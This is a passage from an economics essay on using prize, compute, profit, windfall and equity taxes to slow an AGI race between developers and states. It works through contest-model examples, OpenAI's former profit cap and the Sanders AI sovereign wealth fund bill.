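|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90 | 0 | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 60 | 30 | 40 | 20 | 30 |
| 30 | 60 | 50 | 40 | 30 |
| 0 | 90 | 60 | 60 | 30 |

When money is a third of the prize, a tax that takes all of the money slows the race only as much as a 50 percent tax on effort. A prize tax can halve effort only if money makes up at least half of the prize.

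Sharing M still reduces total effort more than taxing it does. If M is 30 and the winner must give all of it to the two losers, total effort falls to 30, the same as under the 100 percent effort tax.

Nobody has measured how developers value the two parts. Some of A may be the wish to win, which volunteers in laboratory contests also show. Some of it is the fear that someone worse will win. In its *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025), a letter to California's attorney general, OpenAI warned that the growth of its commercial rivals could leave AGI "consolidated in the hands of a few powerful individuals and entities". OpenAI was defending a change to its legal structure at the time, so it had a reason to stress this danger. But a developer that believes the warning has a reason to race even if the government taxes away all its profit.

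### Developers that spend all they can raise

A developer that wants power badly enough may spend everything it can get. Suppose M is 30, A is 60, and each of the three developers would like to spend 20 but has only 10 in cash. Each spends all 10, so total effort is 30. Under a 100 percent effort tax, half of each budget goes to the treasury, so total effort falls to 15. A 100 percent prize tax reduces what each developer would like to spend to 13.3, which is still more than it has, so total effort stays at 30.

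The prize tax does much better if the cash comes from investors who receive profits but no power. Suppose they get the whole of M if their developer wins and nothing if it loses. A one-in-three chance of 30 is worth 10 to them, so they will put up 10 at most. A 50 percent prize tax cuts this to 5, and total effort falls to 15. As long as the developers would like to spend more than investors will give them, total effort is

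**(1−τ)M / ((1+t)c)**

The two tax rates again appear only in the ratio (1−τ)/(1+t), so the taxes have the same effect at matching rates, however large A is. A developer that wants power but needs other people's money to pursue it is therefore as sensitive to a prize tax as one that wants only money.

OpenAI comes closest to this description. It raised $122 billion in March 2026 and by October was seeking about $30 billion more at a valuation above $1.4 trillion, according to the Chinese business press article *OpenAI抢跑融资、Anthropic账单压顶* (吕, 2026). In early November, *OpenAI's Fundraising Efforts Sputter and Stall* (Tangermann, 2026) described the company as falling short of its funding goals. Four days later, *OpenAI reportedly raises $11B in new funding at $1.25T valuation* (Deutscher, 2026) covered a smaller deal at a lower valuation. Investors evidently limit what OpenAI can spend, and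 they would probably offer less if they expected a tax on the winner's profits.

Anthropic has more financial room. Mowshowitz notes that it has raised $141 billion and still has $131 billion on hand, and a new prize tax would not reduce the money investors have already provided. However, Anthropic's compute commitments are about six times its cash, so it will need sales or new funding to meet them.

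Google and Meta can pay for research out of other businesses, but those businesses no longer cover all their spending. S&P Global Market Intelligence forecasts that capital spending at Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft, Meta and Oracle will use up all the cash from their operations in the 2026 to 2028 financial years, according to a Chinese news report, 金融界's *5.8万亿美元砸向AI！五大云厂商资本开支将耗尽经营现金流，2028年净债务预测翻倍* (2026). *大厂AI竞赛，从技术周期走进资本周期* (2026), from the Chinese business site 虎嗅网, reports that new debt at five large cloud companies has risen from 9 to 32 percent of capital spending. The Bank of England expects such companies to issue more than $305 billion of AI-related bonds in 2026, over twice as much as the year before, according to Morningstar's *BOE Warns Scale and Breadth Of AI Financing Poses Threat* (2026).

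More borrowing does not necessarily make these companies more sensitive to a prize tax. Alphabet can repay its lenders from advertising and cloud services whether or not Google wins the race. Lenders are also paid before shareholders, so the tax would usually reduce shareholders' gains first. A lender to an independent lab takes more risk. According to 吕, funds run by Blackstone plan to lend $9 billion for Anthropic's chips at a yield of more than 10 percent.

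Some of AI developers' funding comes from their suppliers. 虎嗅网 describes a financing platform of more than $500 billion that Nvidia has set up with the investment firm Apollo and others. A chip maker that helps its customers borrow earns money on the chips whichever customer wins, so a tax on the winner gives it little reason to stop. In its *Financial Stability Report* (2026), the Bank of England calls AI financing "increasingly complex, circular and opaque". These features also make it hard to predict how much a prize tax would reduce developers' funding.

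So the investor channel is probably strong at OpenAI, weaker for now at Anthropic, and weakest at Google and Meta. An effort tax doesn't depend on these differences, because it reduces how much compute a fixed budget can buy.

### Whether the winner would pay

If the winner is too powerful to tax, the government can't collect even on the monetary part of the prize. The winner might refuse to pay, move abroad, or use its influence to change the law before the tax is due.

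A small chance of such a victory can greatly weaken the tax. Suppose the winner gains an ordinary business worth 50 nine times in ten and a decisive advantage worth 450 one time in ten, so the average prize is 45 + 45, or 90. If the government collects 50 percent from an ordinary winner but nothing from a dominant one, the average prize falls to 67.5 and total effort falls from 60 to 45. Effort would fall to 30 if the dominant winner also paid, so the tax loses half its effect even though a winner would pay it nine times in ten.

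A government might also decide not to collect the tax. Economists usually worry about the opposite problem, that a government may be tempted to tax a company more heavily than promised once the company has built a factory and can't recover the cost. That temptation would make a prize tax more credible, because taxing the winner after the race raises money without discouraging effort the developers have already made. The government would be more likely to relent if it depended on the winner's systems for defence, or if it wanted the company to stay ahead of a foreign rival.

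A government that surprised everyone by collecting in full would get the revenue but wouldn't have slowed the race. The credibility problem is also worst where the advantage is greatest, because a larger lead tends to increase A and make M harder to collect.

### Taking the payment in advance

A government could remove some of the doubt by taking payment while developers are still weak enough to tax. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan proposes an escrow account as security against unsafe deployment, and the same account could collect a prize tax. Suppose each of the three developers deposits 45 with a custodian, who returns the losers' deposits but not the winner's. The gap between winning and losing falls from 90 to 45, and total effort falls from 60 to 30, even if the whole prize is power that no later tax could reach.

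One drawback is that the developers would have to deposit 135 between them, four and a half times what they would then spend on racing. Someone would also have to decide who had won, and the custodian of the deposits would have to be beyond the winner's control, which may be impossible if the winner can dominate governments.

Shares are easier to hand over early because developers don't need cash to do it. If a public fund already owns part of every developer when the race ends, there is no tax bill to dispute. Like the fund, the other shareholders benefit when the winner pays out its profits.

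Ordinary shares may not slow the race, though, because the fund bears part of the cost of racing as well as receiving part of the profits. Suppose the founders own the whole company, it pays for research out of cash it already holds, and they give a fraction s of the shares to the fund. They now receive 1−s of the profits and bear 1−s of the costs, but they keep all of the power. Dividing their expected gain by 1−s gives the untaxed prize that would lead them to the same effort:

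**M + A/(1−s)**

If M is 30, A is 60 and the founders of all three companies give away half of their shares, this prize is 150. Total effort rises from 60 to 100, because the founders are now pursuing their own power partly with other people's money. If the whole prize were money, giving away the shares would leave effort unchanged.

To slow the race, the fund would need a claim on the winner's profits that left the founders with the full cost of racing and that the company couldn't shrink by issuing new shares. Such a claim on half of M would work like a 50 percent prize tax and cut total effort to 50. Votes could do more than either kind of claim if they gave the fund control of the company, because the fund could then order a slower pace directly.

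### OpenAI's profit cap

When OpenAI (2019) created a for-profit company to raise money for compute, it capped what investors and employees could earn, a limit it removed in 2025. First-round investors could receive up to 100 times what they had put in, and any further returns belonged to the nonprofit that controlled the company. The cap worked like a 100 percent tax on any prize above it, collected by the nonprofit. OpenAI also said it was willing to merge with a like-minded organisation, even if investors received nothing, to avoid a race that would make safety hard to prioritise.

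The limit was looser than it sounds. OpenAI negotiated the cap with each investor separately and reserved the right to "update our implementation as the world changes". The forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"* collects the later terms. Altman said in 2021 that the cap was down to single digits, apparently for new investments, but according to press reports in 2023, the caps would rise by 20 percent a year from 2025. At that rate, a cap would double in about four years and be about six times as high after ten.

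In a May 2025 letter to employees, Altman announced the end of the cap (OpenAI, 2025). He wrote that the capped structure "made sense when it looked like there might be one dominant AGI effort", but not in a world with many AGI companies. This is sound reasoning for a company deciding alone, because a cap makes it less attractive to investors than its uncapped rivals. But for a government trying to slow a race, a limit on winnings is most useful when there are many developers, provided that it applies to all of them, because a single developer has nobody to race against.

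OpenAI told California's attorney general that many potential investors had declined to join recent funding rounds because it could not offer them ordinary shares, and that the money it did raise was conditional on a change to its structure. SoftBank alone could have reduced its investment from $30 billion to $20 billion, according to eWeek's *OpenAI Restructures Into For-Profit Company, Retains Nonprofit Control*. This is some evidence that limiting investors' winnings reduces the money available for racing. However, OpenAI was trying to persuade a regulator, and the effect of the cap is hard to separate from that of the rest of its unusual structure. Fortune (2025) gave OpenAI's reported value as $300 billion while the cap was still in place, though investors by then had good reason to expect the cap to be removed.

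Regulators had a chance to preserve the cap. Under Delaware law, the attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, which for OpenAI means all of humanity. *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (Delaware Department of Justice, 2025) lists the conditions she secured before accepting the restructuring, none of which preserved the cap. The nonprofit kept the power to appoint and remove the company's directors, who may consider only the mission when they decide on safety and security. A safety committee can halt the release of a model. Elon Musk, a co-founder of OpenAI, sued over its move away from its nonprofit structure, but a jury found that he had filed too late and did not rule on the merits (Goldman, 2026, *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*).

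The nonprofit, now called the OpenAI Foundation, received shares in place of the cap. According to OpenAI's *Our structure*, it held 26 percent of the company in October 2025, worth about $130 billion. Taylor (2025), in *Built to benefit everyone*, described this as a path to major resources "before AGI arrives". The Foundation no longer has to wait for a victory to become rich, which is the main attraction of early payment. But it exchanged a claim to all returns above the caps for about a quarter of the company, and later share sales can reduce that fraction. 吕 puts OpenAI's valuation in the March 2026 round at about $852 billion. If that figure included the new money and the Foundation bought none of the shares, its stake fell from 26 to about 22 percent.

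The Foundation also holds a warrant, a right to receive extra shares if the share price has risen more than tenfold after 15 years. The warrant is closer to a prize tax, because it takes the most from other shareholders if the company wins on a very large scale. OpenAI describes the extra stake only as "significant". The 15-year wait is far longer than the 18-month takeoff of Gan's racing labs.

The cap lasted while the prize seemed distant and disappeared as the prize came closer, which is a bad sign for voluntary promises such as the Windfall Clause. A tax would be harder to escape, since a company can't negotiate it away with its investors, and domestic rivals would pay it too. Foreign rivals wouldn't pay it, so a national prize tax could come under the same pressure that ended the cap.

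### States as racers

When governments themselves race, no higher authority can tax them, so neither the money nor the advantage a state wins can be taxed. A state can even return the revenue from a domestic prize tax to its own companies as research funding.

A rival can still raise a state's cost of effort by refusing to sell it chips, which works like an effort tax that raises no revenue. Suppose two states race in a Tullock contest for a prize of 90, with m = 1 and a unit cost of 1, so each makes an effort of 22.5. If export controls double one state's cost, its effort falls to 10 and its rival's to 20. The restricted state's chance of winning falls from a half to a third, which gives it a strong reason to build its own chip factories or to retaliate.

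States can race in ways that don't require compute, such as sabotage. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) models the United States and China as players who would both grow fastest by cooperating, but who each do better by sabotaging the other. Narrowing the gap between winning and losing makes sabotage less attractive, but raising the price of chips does not. Root finds that the prospect of "wonder weapons" worsens the rivalry, while growing risks of misuse or loss of control could eventually make cooperation possible.

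A treaty could limit effort or share the prize. In an essay in *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that traditional arms control suits AI badly because civilian and military systems are often identical, so inspectors would need access to both economic and military secrets. They propose that leading states and companies form a cartel to enforce standards that distinguish military systems from civilian ones. This could help governments verify how a rival uses AI, but it would not by itself limit research.

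Tan favours a treaty under which the winner pays the follower. In the earlier example of his model, the follower must receive a third of the winnings, so if only a third of the winnings is money, the winner must hand over all of that money. A more damaging catastrophe requires a 48 percent share, which money alone can't provide. The states would then have to share part of the advantage itself, for example by giving each other access to their most capable systems.

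The treaty also has to be enforceable after one state has won. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* assumes that the first state to reach AGI effectively ends the sovereignty of the second. The losing state could not then make the winner pay, so a promise to pay would be least credible in the race Tan describes.

In the collection by Kreps and colleagues, the political scientist James Fearon gives a reason to doubt this assumption. He argues that AGI is unlikely to allow a reliable first strike against a well-prepared nuclear power or a perfect defence against one. The loser could hide or move its weapons, and the winner could never test its plan under real conditions. If he is right, a nuclear-armed loser would keep enough power to bargain over payment, and being first would be worth less to begin with. But in the same collection, Karl Mueller points out that stability depends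 on what leaders believe. If they expect the winner to disarm everyone else, they will race for that prize and put little trust in a promise to share it.

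## Which part of the winner's gain has to be taxed

A tax can fail to slow a race even when the winner pays all of it. The prize tax discussed so far takes a share of the winner's gain and allows no deduction for racing costs. Few taxes on companies work this way. Most apply to profit after costs, and to the losers' profits as well as the winner's. Either difference can cancel the tax's effect on effort.

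### What a deduction gives back

Let d be the fraction of racing costs that developers may deduct, and suppose for now that the government pays a refund to any developer that makes a loss. A profit tax at rate τ lowers the prize from V to (1−τ)V, but it also lowers the cost of a unit of effort from c to (1−dτ)c. It therefore multiplies total effort by

**(1−τ) / (1−dτ)**

If developers can deduct all their costs, d is 1, so the fraction is also 1 and the tax doesn't change effort at any rate below 100 percent. With a 50 percent tax, for example, the government takes half of the winnings and pays half of the costs, so any research that was worth its cost before the tax is still worth it afterwards.

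Governments rarely pay such refunds, so a developer that loses the race and has no other business may have no income to deduct its costs from. If only the winner can deduct, the tax slows the race, but less than a tax with no deduction would. The table shows the effect of a 50 percent tax in the running example, where total effort is 60 without the tax.

| Racing costs under a 50% profit tax | Total effort |
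|---|---|
| Nobody can deduct them | 30 |
| Every racer can deduct half | 40 |
| Only the winner can deduct them, in full | 41.5 |
| Every racer can deduct them in full | 60 |

### How American law treats racing costs

US tax rules are close to those in the last row for developers with large profits elsewhere. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 permanently restored the right to deduct the full price of new equipment, including chips and servers, in the first year. It also let companies immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States, including software development, which they previously had to spread over five years. Wages and cloud rental are deductible too. The main exceptions are data centre buildings, which companies write off over 39 years, and research done abroad, which they write off over 15.

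A higher corporate tax rate would therefore do little to slow these developers. A separate tax credit for research encourages them to increase their effort. If the credit were worth 5 percent of all racing costs, it and the present 21 percent corporate tax would together raise total effort from 60 to 64.

To give a sense of how much the deductions are worth, Ramzanali reports that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia together received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025, and that the first four had effective tax rates of between 1.4 and 7.9 percent. These rates are low partly because a company that is building quickly takes its deductions now and pays tax on the resulting profits later, so a future winner could still owe the tax.

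The two proposals Leddy describes, from Senators Wyden and Warner, would both end the immediate deduction for data centres. If developers had to spread all their racing costs over five years, total effort would fall only from 60 to about 58 at a 21 percent tax rate, because they would still get the whole deduction eventually. At a 50 percent rate, it would fall to about 53. Spreading the deduction and raising the tax rate would therefore reduce effort more together than either would alone.

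A start-up that makes a loss, by contrast, can carry it forward and deduct it from later profits, but the loss earns no interest and can cancel at most 80 percent of a later year's taxable income. A start-up that wins the race therefore gets most of its deduction, but some years late, while one that fails gets nothing unless a profitable company buys it. Even then, the law limits how fast the buyer can use the losses.

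The same profit tax therefore slows start-ups but not their richest rivals. Suppose one of the three developers in the running example is an incumbent that can deduct its racing costs from other profits whether it wins or loses, while the other two are start-ups that can deduct theirs only if they win. At a 21 percent rate, the incumbent spends 21.3 and each start-up spends 17, so the incumbent wins 39 percent of the time, up from a third without a tax. At 50 percent, the incumbent spends 22.5, more than the 20 it would spend without a tax, while each start-up spends 10.4, and the incumbent wins 52 percent of the time. Total effort falls from 60 without a tax to 43, and the start-ups account for the whole reduction.

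A future tax could still slow the incumbents if its rate were higher than the rate at which they deduct their costs today. A developer that saves 21 cents in tax on each dollar of research, and expects to pay 50 cents on each dollar of winnings, has less reason to race. If this were true of all three developers, total effort would be 60 × 0.5/0.79, or 38. But they would have to expect the higher rate while they were still racing, and lawmakers may not give them much reason to. According to Roll Call, there is little urgency about taxing AI partly because many AI companies aren't yet profitable, and an analyst at the Bipartisan Policy Center suggested that strong profits could be the signal to act.

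### The gap and the level

Deductions matter because they change the cost of racing. Separately, most business taxes also fall on profits a developer would earn without winning. Taxing those profits doesn't change effort in the Tullock contest, where effort depends only on the gap between the payoffs from winning and losing, but it does if a catastrophe could also destroy the developer's existing business.

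Gan's three labs each keep a business worth 1 if they survive, and one of them also wins a prize of 3, so the prize is half of everything the labs could earn. To check these assumptions, Gan recalculates the race with the prize as a quarter, and then three quarters, of the total. Gan doesn't discuss taxes at this point, but a two-thirds tax on the prize alone would lower its share from a half to a quarter, and a two-thirds tax on the surviving businesses alone would raise it to three quarters. The two checks can therefore serve as estimates of what such taxes would do.

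| What a two-thirds tax falls on | Winner keeps | Each loser keeps | Research share of compute | Length of takeoff | Risk of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | 4 | 1 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |
| The prize | 2 | 1 | 8% | 29 months | 49% |
| The business every surviving lab keeps | 3.33 | 0.33 | 95% | 15 months | 81% |
| Both | 1.33 | 0.33 | 50% | 18 months | 75% |

If the labs survive, the tax on the prize and the tax on the surviving businesses each raise 2 units. The tax on the prize slows the race sharply, but the tax on the surviving businesses speeds it up, even though that tax doesn't change the gap between winning and losing.

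The reason is that the main downside of speed for Gan's labs is the risk of losing what they have. Without a tax, a lab's expected payoff is 2 if there is no catastrophe, and a month's lead is worth 0.05, or 2.5 percent of that payoff. The tax on the prize cuts the value of the lead to a third but the payoff only to 1.33, so the lead is worth 1.25 percent of the payoff. The tax on the surviving businesses also cuts the payoff to 1.33, but the lead is still worth 0.05, which is now 3.75 percent of the payoff. Under this tax, a lab accepts more danger for the same chance of gaining 3 because it has less to lose.

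An ordinary profit tax belongs in the last row because it takes the same fraction of every lab's profit. It would leave these labs racing exactly as before, even if they couldn't deduct anything. A government that wants to slow them has to take a larger fraction from the winner than from the losers. Dividing the prize tax revenue equally among all surviving labs would slow them further, because each would have more to lose. The prize tax alone lowers a lab's hurdle for accepting a month's delay from 8.3 to 4.5 percent, and sharing the revenue this way would lower it to 3.25 percent.

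The size of these effects depends on Gan's assumption that the prize is half of what the labs could earn. The speed of the race determines only how strong the contest is overall, so a smaller prize in a more decisive contest would fit the same speed equally well. The two-thirds tax would lower the hurdle to 3.75 percent if the prize were a quarter of the total, but only to 5.75 percent if it were three quarters. The same rate therefore lowers the hurdle least when the prize is many times larger than everything else a developer owns, which is how people who expect a decisive strategic advantage imagine it.

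### A tax that rises with the lead

A flat profit tax doesn't change the point at which the two firms in Fudenberg and Koh's model stop advancing. Each firm weighs the hazard of disaster against the percentage by which another step raises its profit, π. That percentage is the slope of log π, and a tax at rate τ doesn't change the slope because it only adds a constant, log(1−τ), to log π.

A tax whose rate rises with a firm's lead does change the slope. Fudenberg and Koh don't model such a tax, but they prove that reducing the percentage gain from each step never increases how far the firms can go. In the earlier example, better technology raises a firm's profit by 30 percent a year, and taking customers from its rival raises it by another 50 percent.

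Market share is one way to measure the lead. The table compares a flat tax with two taxes that depend on the firm's share. The fraction of profit that a firm keeps falls with the square root of its share under the moderate tax, and in proportion to its share under the steep one.

| | Flat tax | Moderate dominance tax | Steep dominance tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rate at a quarter of the market | 50% | 29% | 0% |
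| Rate at half of the market | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Rate at three quarters | 50% | 59% | 67% |
| Rate for a monopolist | 50% | 65% | 75% |
| Firms stop after at most | 3.5 years | 2.5 years | 1 year |
| Chance of disaster by then | 78% | 58% | 22% |

While the two firms are level, each has half the market and pays 50 percent under all three taxes. The stopping time differs between the taxes because the rate for a firm that pulls ahead differs. Under the steep tax, a firm gains nothing by taking customers from its rival, so its only remaining gain is the 30 percent that comes from better technology.

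A fixed charge has the opposite effect. If every firm paid the same amount whatever its position, each advance would raise the profit left after the charge by a larger percentage, and the firms would go further. Fudenberg and Koh find the same pattern in an example where technology lowers production costs. When the highest price any customer would pay is five times the initial unit cost, the two firms can advance for about seven months. When it is nine times the cost, they stop at once, because they already earn so much that a further saving would raise their profit by only a small percentage.

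A dominance tax is unlikely to work this neatly in practice. A tax office would have to decide what counts as the AI market, and a leader could lower its share by raising prices or turning customers away. It could also keep its best model for its own research, and so have a large technical lead but a small market share. The steep schedule also subsidizes firms with less than a quarter of the market, so it might attract small firms that only want the payment.

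### Windfall taxes and revenue taxes

Gordon and Patel include windfall profits taxes on AI companies among the ideas lawmakers are discussing, and Ramzanali lists such a tax as one option. A windfall tax exempts ordinary profit and takes a share of the rest, so it comes closer than other familiar taxes to taxing the gap, provided lawmakers set the exemption at the right level.

Suppose each of the three developers in the running example also has an ordinary business worth 30, so the winner gets 120 and each loser 30. A 50 percent tax on everything, without deductions, lowers the gap between winner and loser from 90 to 45 and total effort to 30. Exempting the first 30 also lowers the gap to 45, but developers keep the full value of their ordinary businesses and so have more to lose. If the exemption is 60, the winner keeps 90, the gap is 60 and total effort is 40. The best exemption is therefore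 about what a loser earns, because a higher one leaves part of the prize untaxed and a lower one taxes the businesses that make developers cautious.

Lawmakers could also lose much of the tax's effect by defining ordinary profit too broadly. American wartime excess profits taxes let companies exempt a set return on their invested capital. In an AI race, such a rule would let a developer enlarge its exemption by buying more chips. If the tax fell only on winnings above one and a half times what the winner had spent on the race, a 50 percent rate would cut total effort only from 60 to 51.

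Revenue taxes avoid the problem of deductions because they don't allow any. They also take a larger share of profit than of revenue. In the earlier example, the prize of 90 was 150 in sales minus 60 for the compute to serve customers. A 3 percent revenue tax takes 4.5, which is 5 percent of the prize, and total effort falls from 60 to 57.

But a flat revenue tax takes the largest share of profit from the companies with the thinnest margins, which may well be the losers. Suppose the winner in Gan's model earns its 4 units on sales of 8, while each loser earns 1 unit on sales of 4. A 10 percent revenue tax leaves the winner with 3.2 and each loser with 0.6. The gap narrows from 3 to 2.6, but the losers' profit falls by a larger percentage than the winner's. The hurdle then rises from 8.3 to 9.6 percent, so the labs race harder than without the tax.

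If the tax exempted the first 4 units of sales, the winner would keep 3.6, the losers would keep everything, and the hurdle would fall to 7.7 percent. A progressive revenue tax is therefore better for slowing a race than a flat one like the 3 percent minimum in Casar's bill. In February, Senator Brian Schatz was preparing a progressive excise tax on AI companies' revenue, according to Inshorts' *US Senator Schatz proposes a tax on AI companies' revenue* (2026). His concern was job losses. The effect of such a tax on the race would depend on how steeply the rate rose between a losing company's sales and a winning one's.

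### Half of the shares

The largest proposal of 2026, the *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, would take shares instead of money. U.S. Senator Bernie Sanders introduced it on June 18. Any company with more than $200 million a year in gross receipts from AI services, AI data centres, computing hardware for AI or advanced robotics would have to give half of its equity to a public fund. American Action Forum's critical analysis, *An End to AI Competition?*, explains that a company with 100 shares would have to create 100 new ones for the government. Sanders's office estimates in *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund* that the fund could initially pay everyone in America more than $1,000 a year.

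The fund would own half of every large developer, whether it won or lost, so it fails the test of taxing the gap more than the level. It also fails the test of deductions, at least for research that a company pays for with cash it already has. The fund would bear half of any loss in a company's value, even though the government would have paid nothing for the shares. According to the press release, the companies would bear such losses and the government wouldn't. As with the public fund discussed earlier, total effort would therefore stay at 60 if founders cared only about money, and it could rise if they also wanted power.

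This result changes for companies that raise new money, because a company that issued more shares later would have to give the fund an equal number. Axios' *Bernie Sanders unveils AI "tax" plan* (2026) notes that this includes shares given to employees. If a developer raises 10 from new investors, they must receive shares worth 10, and the fund receives shares worth another 10. The old and new private shareholders together have put in the full 10, but they still own half of the company and get half of what the money earns. For research financed this way, the bill works like a 50 percent prize tax, and total effort falls from 60 to 30.

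Developers could respond by borrowing instead of issuing shares, because half of the money used to repay the debt would belong to the fund. They could also pay their staff in cash, which would cost the private shareholders half as much as paying the same amount in shares. So the clause would slow a developer with large reserves or good credit much less than one that depends on selling shares.

The bill would most affect a laboratory that sold nothing during the race. Such a laboratory would stay below the $200 million threshold and bear all its own costs, then lose half of its equity when it won and began to earn money. For that developer, the bill is a true prize tax if its owners expect the law to last.

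The bill would also require each company to separate its AI business from its other businesses within 90 days, which could slow the incumbents more than losing shares would. The AI business couldn't belong to a company in another line of business, and the two couldn't share directors. Google could then no longer fund its AI research from search advertising, or use losses on that research to reduce the tax on its advertising profits. The separated business would probably keep the profits from Google's data centres, which the bill counts as AI, but it would have to rely more on raising its own money, as a start-up does.

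### Half of the votes

A shareholding can also slow a race through the votes that come with the shares. Sanders says that Americans must be able to slow AI down, and his bill relies on a seven-member commission to do this by voting the fund's shares. The fund would receive half of every class of shares, including those with extra voting rights, so a founder who held 60 percent of the votes would be left with 30 percent. With exactly half of the votes, the commission could block a proposal that needed a majority of shareholders, but it couldn't pass one on its own.

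The commission would also choose as many directors as its shares allowed. Shareholders might sue ordinary directors who held back profitable research. The U.S. Senate bill protects the fund's directors from such lawsuits and lets them put public safety and worker welfare ahead of the company's financial interests, so they could vote against a dangerous project that the company expected to be profitable.

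Yet the bill forbids the commission to use its votes in competing companies in a way that coordinates how they compete. The commission could hold back one developer for reasons specific to that company, but setting a common pace for all of them might well break the ban. In Gan's model, holding back one lab reduces the risk far less than a common rule does. American Action Forum doubts that anyone could enforce the ban when the fund's directors in every company have the same goals, and warns that these directors could coordinate the whole industry. The ability to do so would be the most useful power in the bill for a government that wanted a slower race.

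The fund would have a financial reason to use it. In the running example, the three developers together win 90 and spend 60, so half of their combined profit is 15. If total effort fell to 30, half of the profit would be 30. Because the fund would own half of every developer, it would gain nothing when one of them beat another. It could still gain if one of them beat a foreign rival, though, and the government behind the fund might come to depend on the income. In Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*, Tad DeHaven of the Cato Institute argues that a government can't be a neutral regulator of companies it partly owns.

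Ownership and control can be separated. As a condition of Nippon Steel's purchase of U.S. Steel, the Trump administration obtained a "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over certain decisions without a large stake in the company. A similar share in each AI developer could let a government refuse a training run without paying for any of the research. A public fund with non-voting shares, by contrast, could pay every citizen a dividend without slowing the race. OpenAI and Anthropic have both proposed public funds of some kind, but their support is little evidence of whether they would accept a slower pace.

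President Trump has also proposed that the government take stakes in AI companies, but Fortune (2026) reported in June that the White House hadn't said how large the stakes would be or how it would use them. Sanders's bill has been in committee since the day he introduced it (BillTrack50, *American A.I. Sovereign Wealth Fund Act*, 2026), and Roll Call (2026) considered it unlikely to become law under a Republican Congress.

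## Whether each tax makes developers more careful or more reckless

Slowing the race does not always make it safer. A developer can get ahead by buying more compute, but also by skipping safety work, for example by testing a new model for a week instead of a month. A tax office can count chips but not skipped tests, so a tax on compute may change how much safety work developers skip without the government seeing it.

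A shortcut, z, is a piece of skipped safety work. Shortcuts hurt a developer even if no catastrophe follows, because customers leave, staff resign or someone sues. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (2026) models companies that build products on a developer's AI and bear the costs when it misbehaves. These companies will pay more for access to a safer model, so a developer that skimps on safety earns less, whether or not it is winning the race.

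### Compute and shortcuts

Suppose a racer's weight in the Tullock contest is the square root of x times z, so it needs some compute and some shortcuts to compete. Let c be the cost of a unit of compute and k the private cost of a shortcut, and let W be the combined weight of the rivals. With m = 1, the racer's expected gain is

V·√(xz) / (√(xz) + W) − cx − kz

Taking the derivative with respect to x, then to z, and setting each to zero for n equal racers gives

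**x = (n−1)V/(2n²c) and z = (n−1)V/(2n²k)**

In the running example, with k also equal to 1, each developer chooses 10 units of compute and takes 10 shortcuts. A 100 percent compute tax doubles c, which appears only in the formula for compute, so each developer chooses 5 units of compute and still takes 10 shortcuts. A 50 percent prize tax halves V in both formulas, so each developer chooses 5 units of compute and takes 5 shortcuts.

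If the danger depends only on the number of shortcuts, the compute tax doesn't reduce it. If a skipped test is more dangerous on a more powerful system, so that the danger is proportional to x times z, the compute tax halves the danger and the prize tax cuts it to a quarter.

The prize tax has a larger effect because a racer weighs every cost against the prize. Dividing the expected gain by 1−τ, as in the proof that the two taxes are equivalent, shows that a 50 percent prize tax changes behaviour exactly as doubling all the racer's other costs would. Those costs include the private cost of shortcuts, which no tax office can observe, whereas the compute tax doubles only the cost of compute.

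This advantage shrinks if part of the prize can't be taxed. If only a third of the 90 is money, and only the money can be taxed, a 50 percent prize tax leaves a prize of 75, and each developer chooses 8.3 of both.

### Whether shortcuts replace compute

The number of shortcuts stayed at 10 under the compute tax because two effects cancelled out. Dearer compute gives a racer a reason to rely more on shortcuts, but a racer with less compute also gets less out of each shortcut. The balance depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which is the percentage by which the ratio of shortcuts to compute rises when compute becomes 1 percent more expensive. The square-root formula is the case where σ is 1. With other values, and everything else in the example the same, a compute tax at rate t gives

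z = 20 / (1 + (1+t)^(1−σ))

| σ | Compute under a 100% compute tax | Shortcuts under a 100% compute tax | Each under a 50% prize tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (fixed proportions) | 6.7 | 6.7 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5.9 | 8.3 | 5 |
| 1 | 5 | 10 | 5 |
| 2 | 3.3 | 13.3 | 5 |
| 3 | 2 | 16 | 5 |

A compute tax therefore increases shortcuts when σ is above 1 and reduces them when σ is below 1. The prize tax halves both in every row.

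It isn't clear which row describes AI. A developer short of chips can catch up by releasing its model a month early, which makes shortcuts a substitute for compute. But a developer with more chips also produces more models that need testing, so it saves more time by skipping the tests, which makes shortcuts and compute complements. Gan's labs respond to compulsory safety work by doing more research, as they would if shortcuts and compute were substitutes.

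The best evidence on this kind of substitution comes from banks. After the 2007–2008 financial crisis, many European governments taxed bank borrowing because a bank that borrows heavily is more likely to fail. *Can taxes tame the banks?* (Devereux, Johannesen and Vella, 2015) compared more than 2,700 banks in countries with and without such taxes between 2004 and 2012. The taxed banks borrowed less and relied more on their shareholders' money, as governments had intended. They also bought riskier assets, which offset about half of the reduction in risk, or all of it when the comparison accounted for different shocks in different regions of Europe.

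The banks that were riskiest to begin with hardly became safer, and any reduction in total risk was concentrated among banks that posed little or no threat to financial stability, according to the journal version of *Can taxes tame the banks?*. If AI developers reacted in the same way, a compute tax would mostly make the careful ones safer. The parallel is loose, though, because Devereux and colleagues explain the shift partly by capital rules that let a bank with more of its own money hold riskier assets, and AI developers face no such rules. The result shows that firms move risk into what the tax doesn't cover, but it can't give a value of σ for AI.

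The bank study also suggests fixing the tax by adjusting it for the riskiness of the assets. For AI, the rate of the compute tax would rise with the number of shortcuts a developer takes. If the rate in the square-root example were 20 percent per shortcut, every developer would choose 5 units of compute and 5 shortcuts. Each would then pay a rate of 100 percent, but would take half as many shortcuts as under a flat tax at that rate. But someone would have to count the shortcuts, and an inspector who could do that could also fine developers for them directly.

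### When a disaster is the only cost of a shortcut

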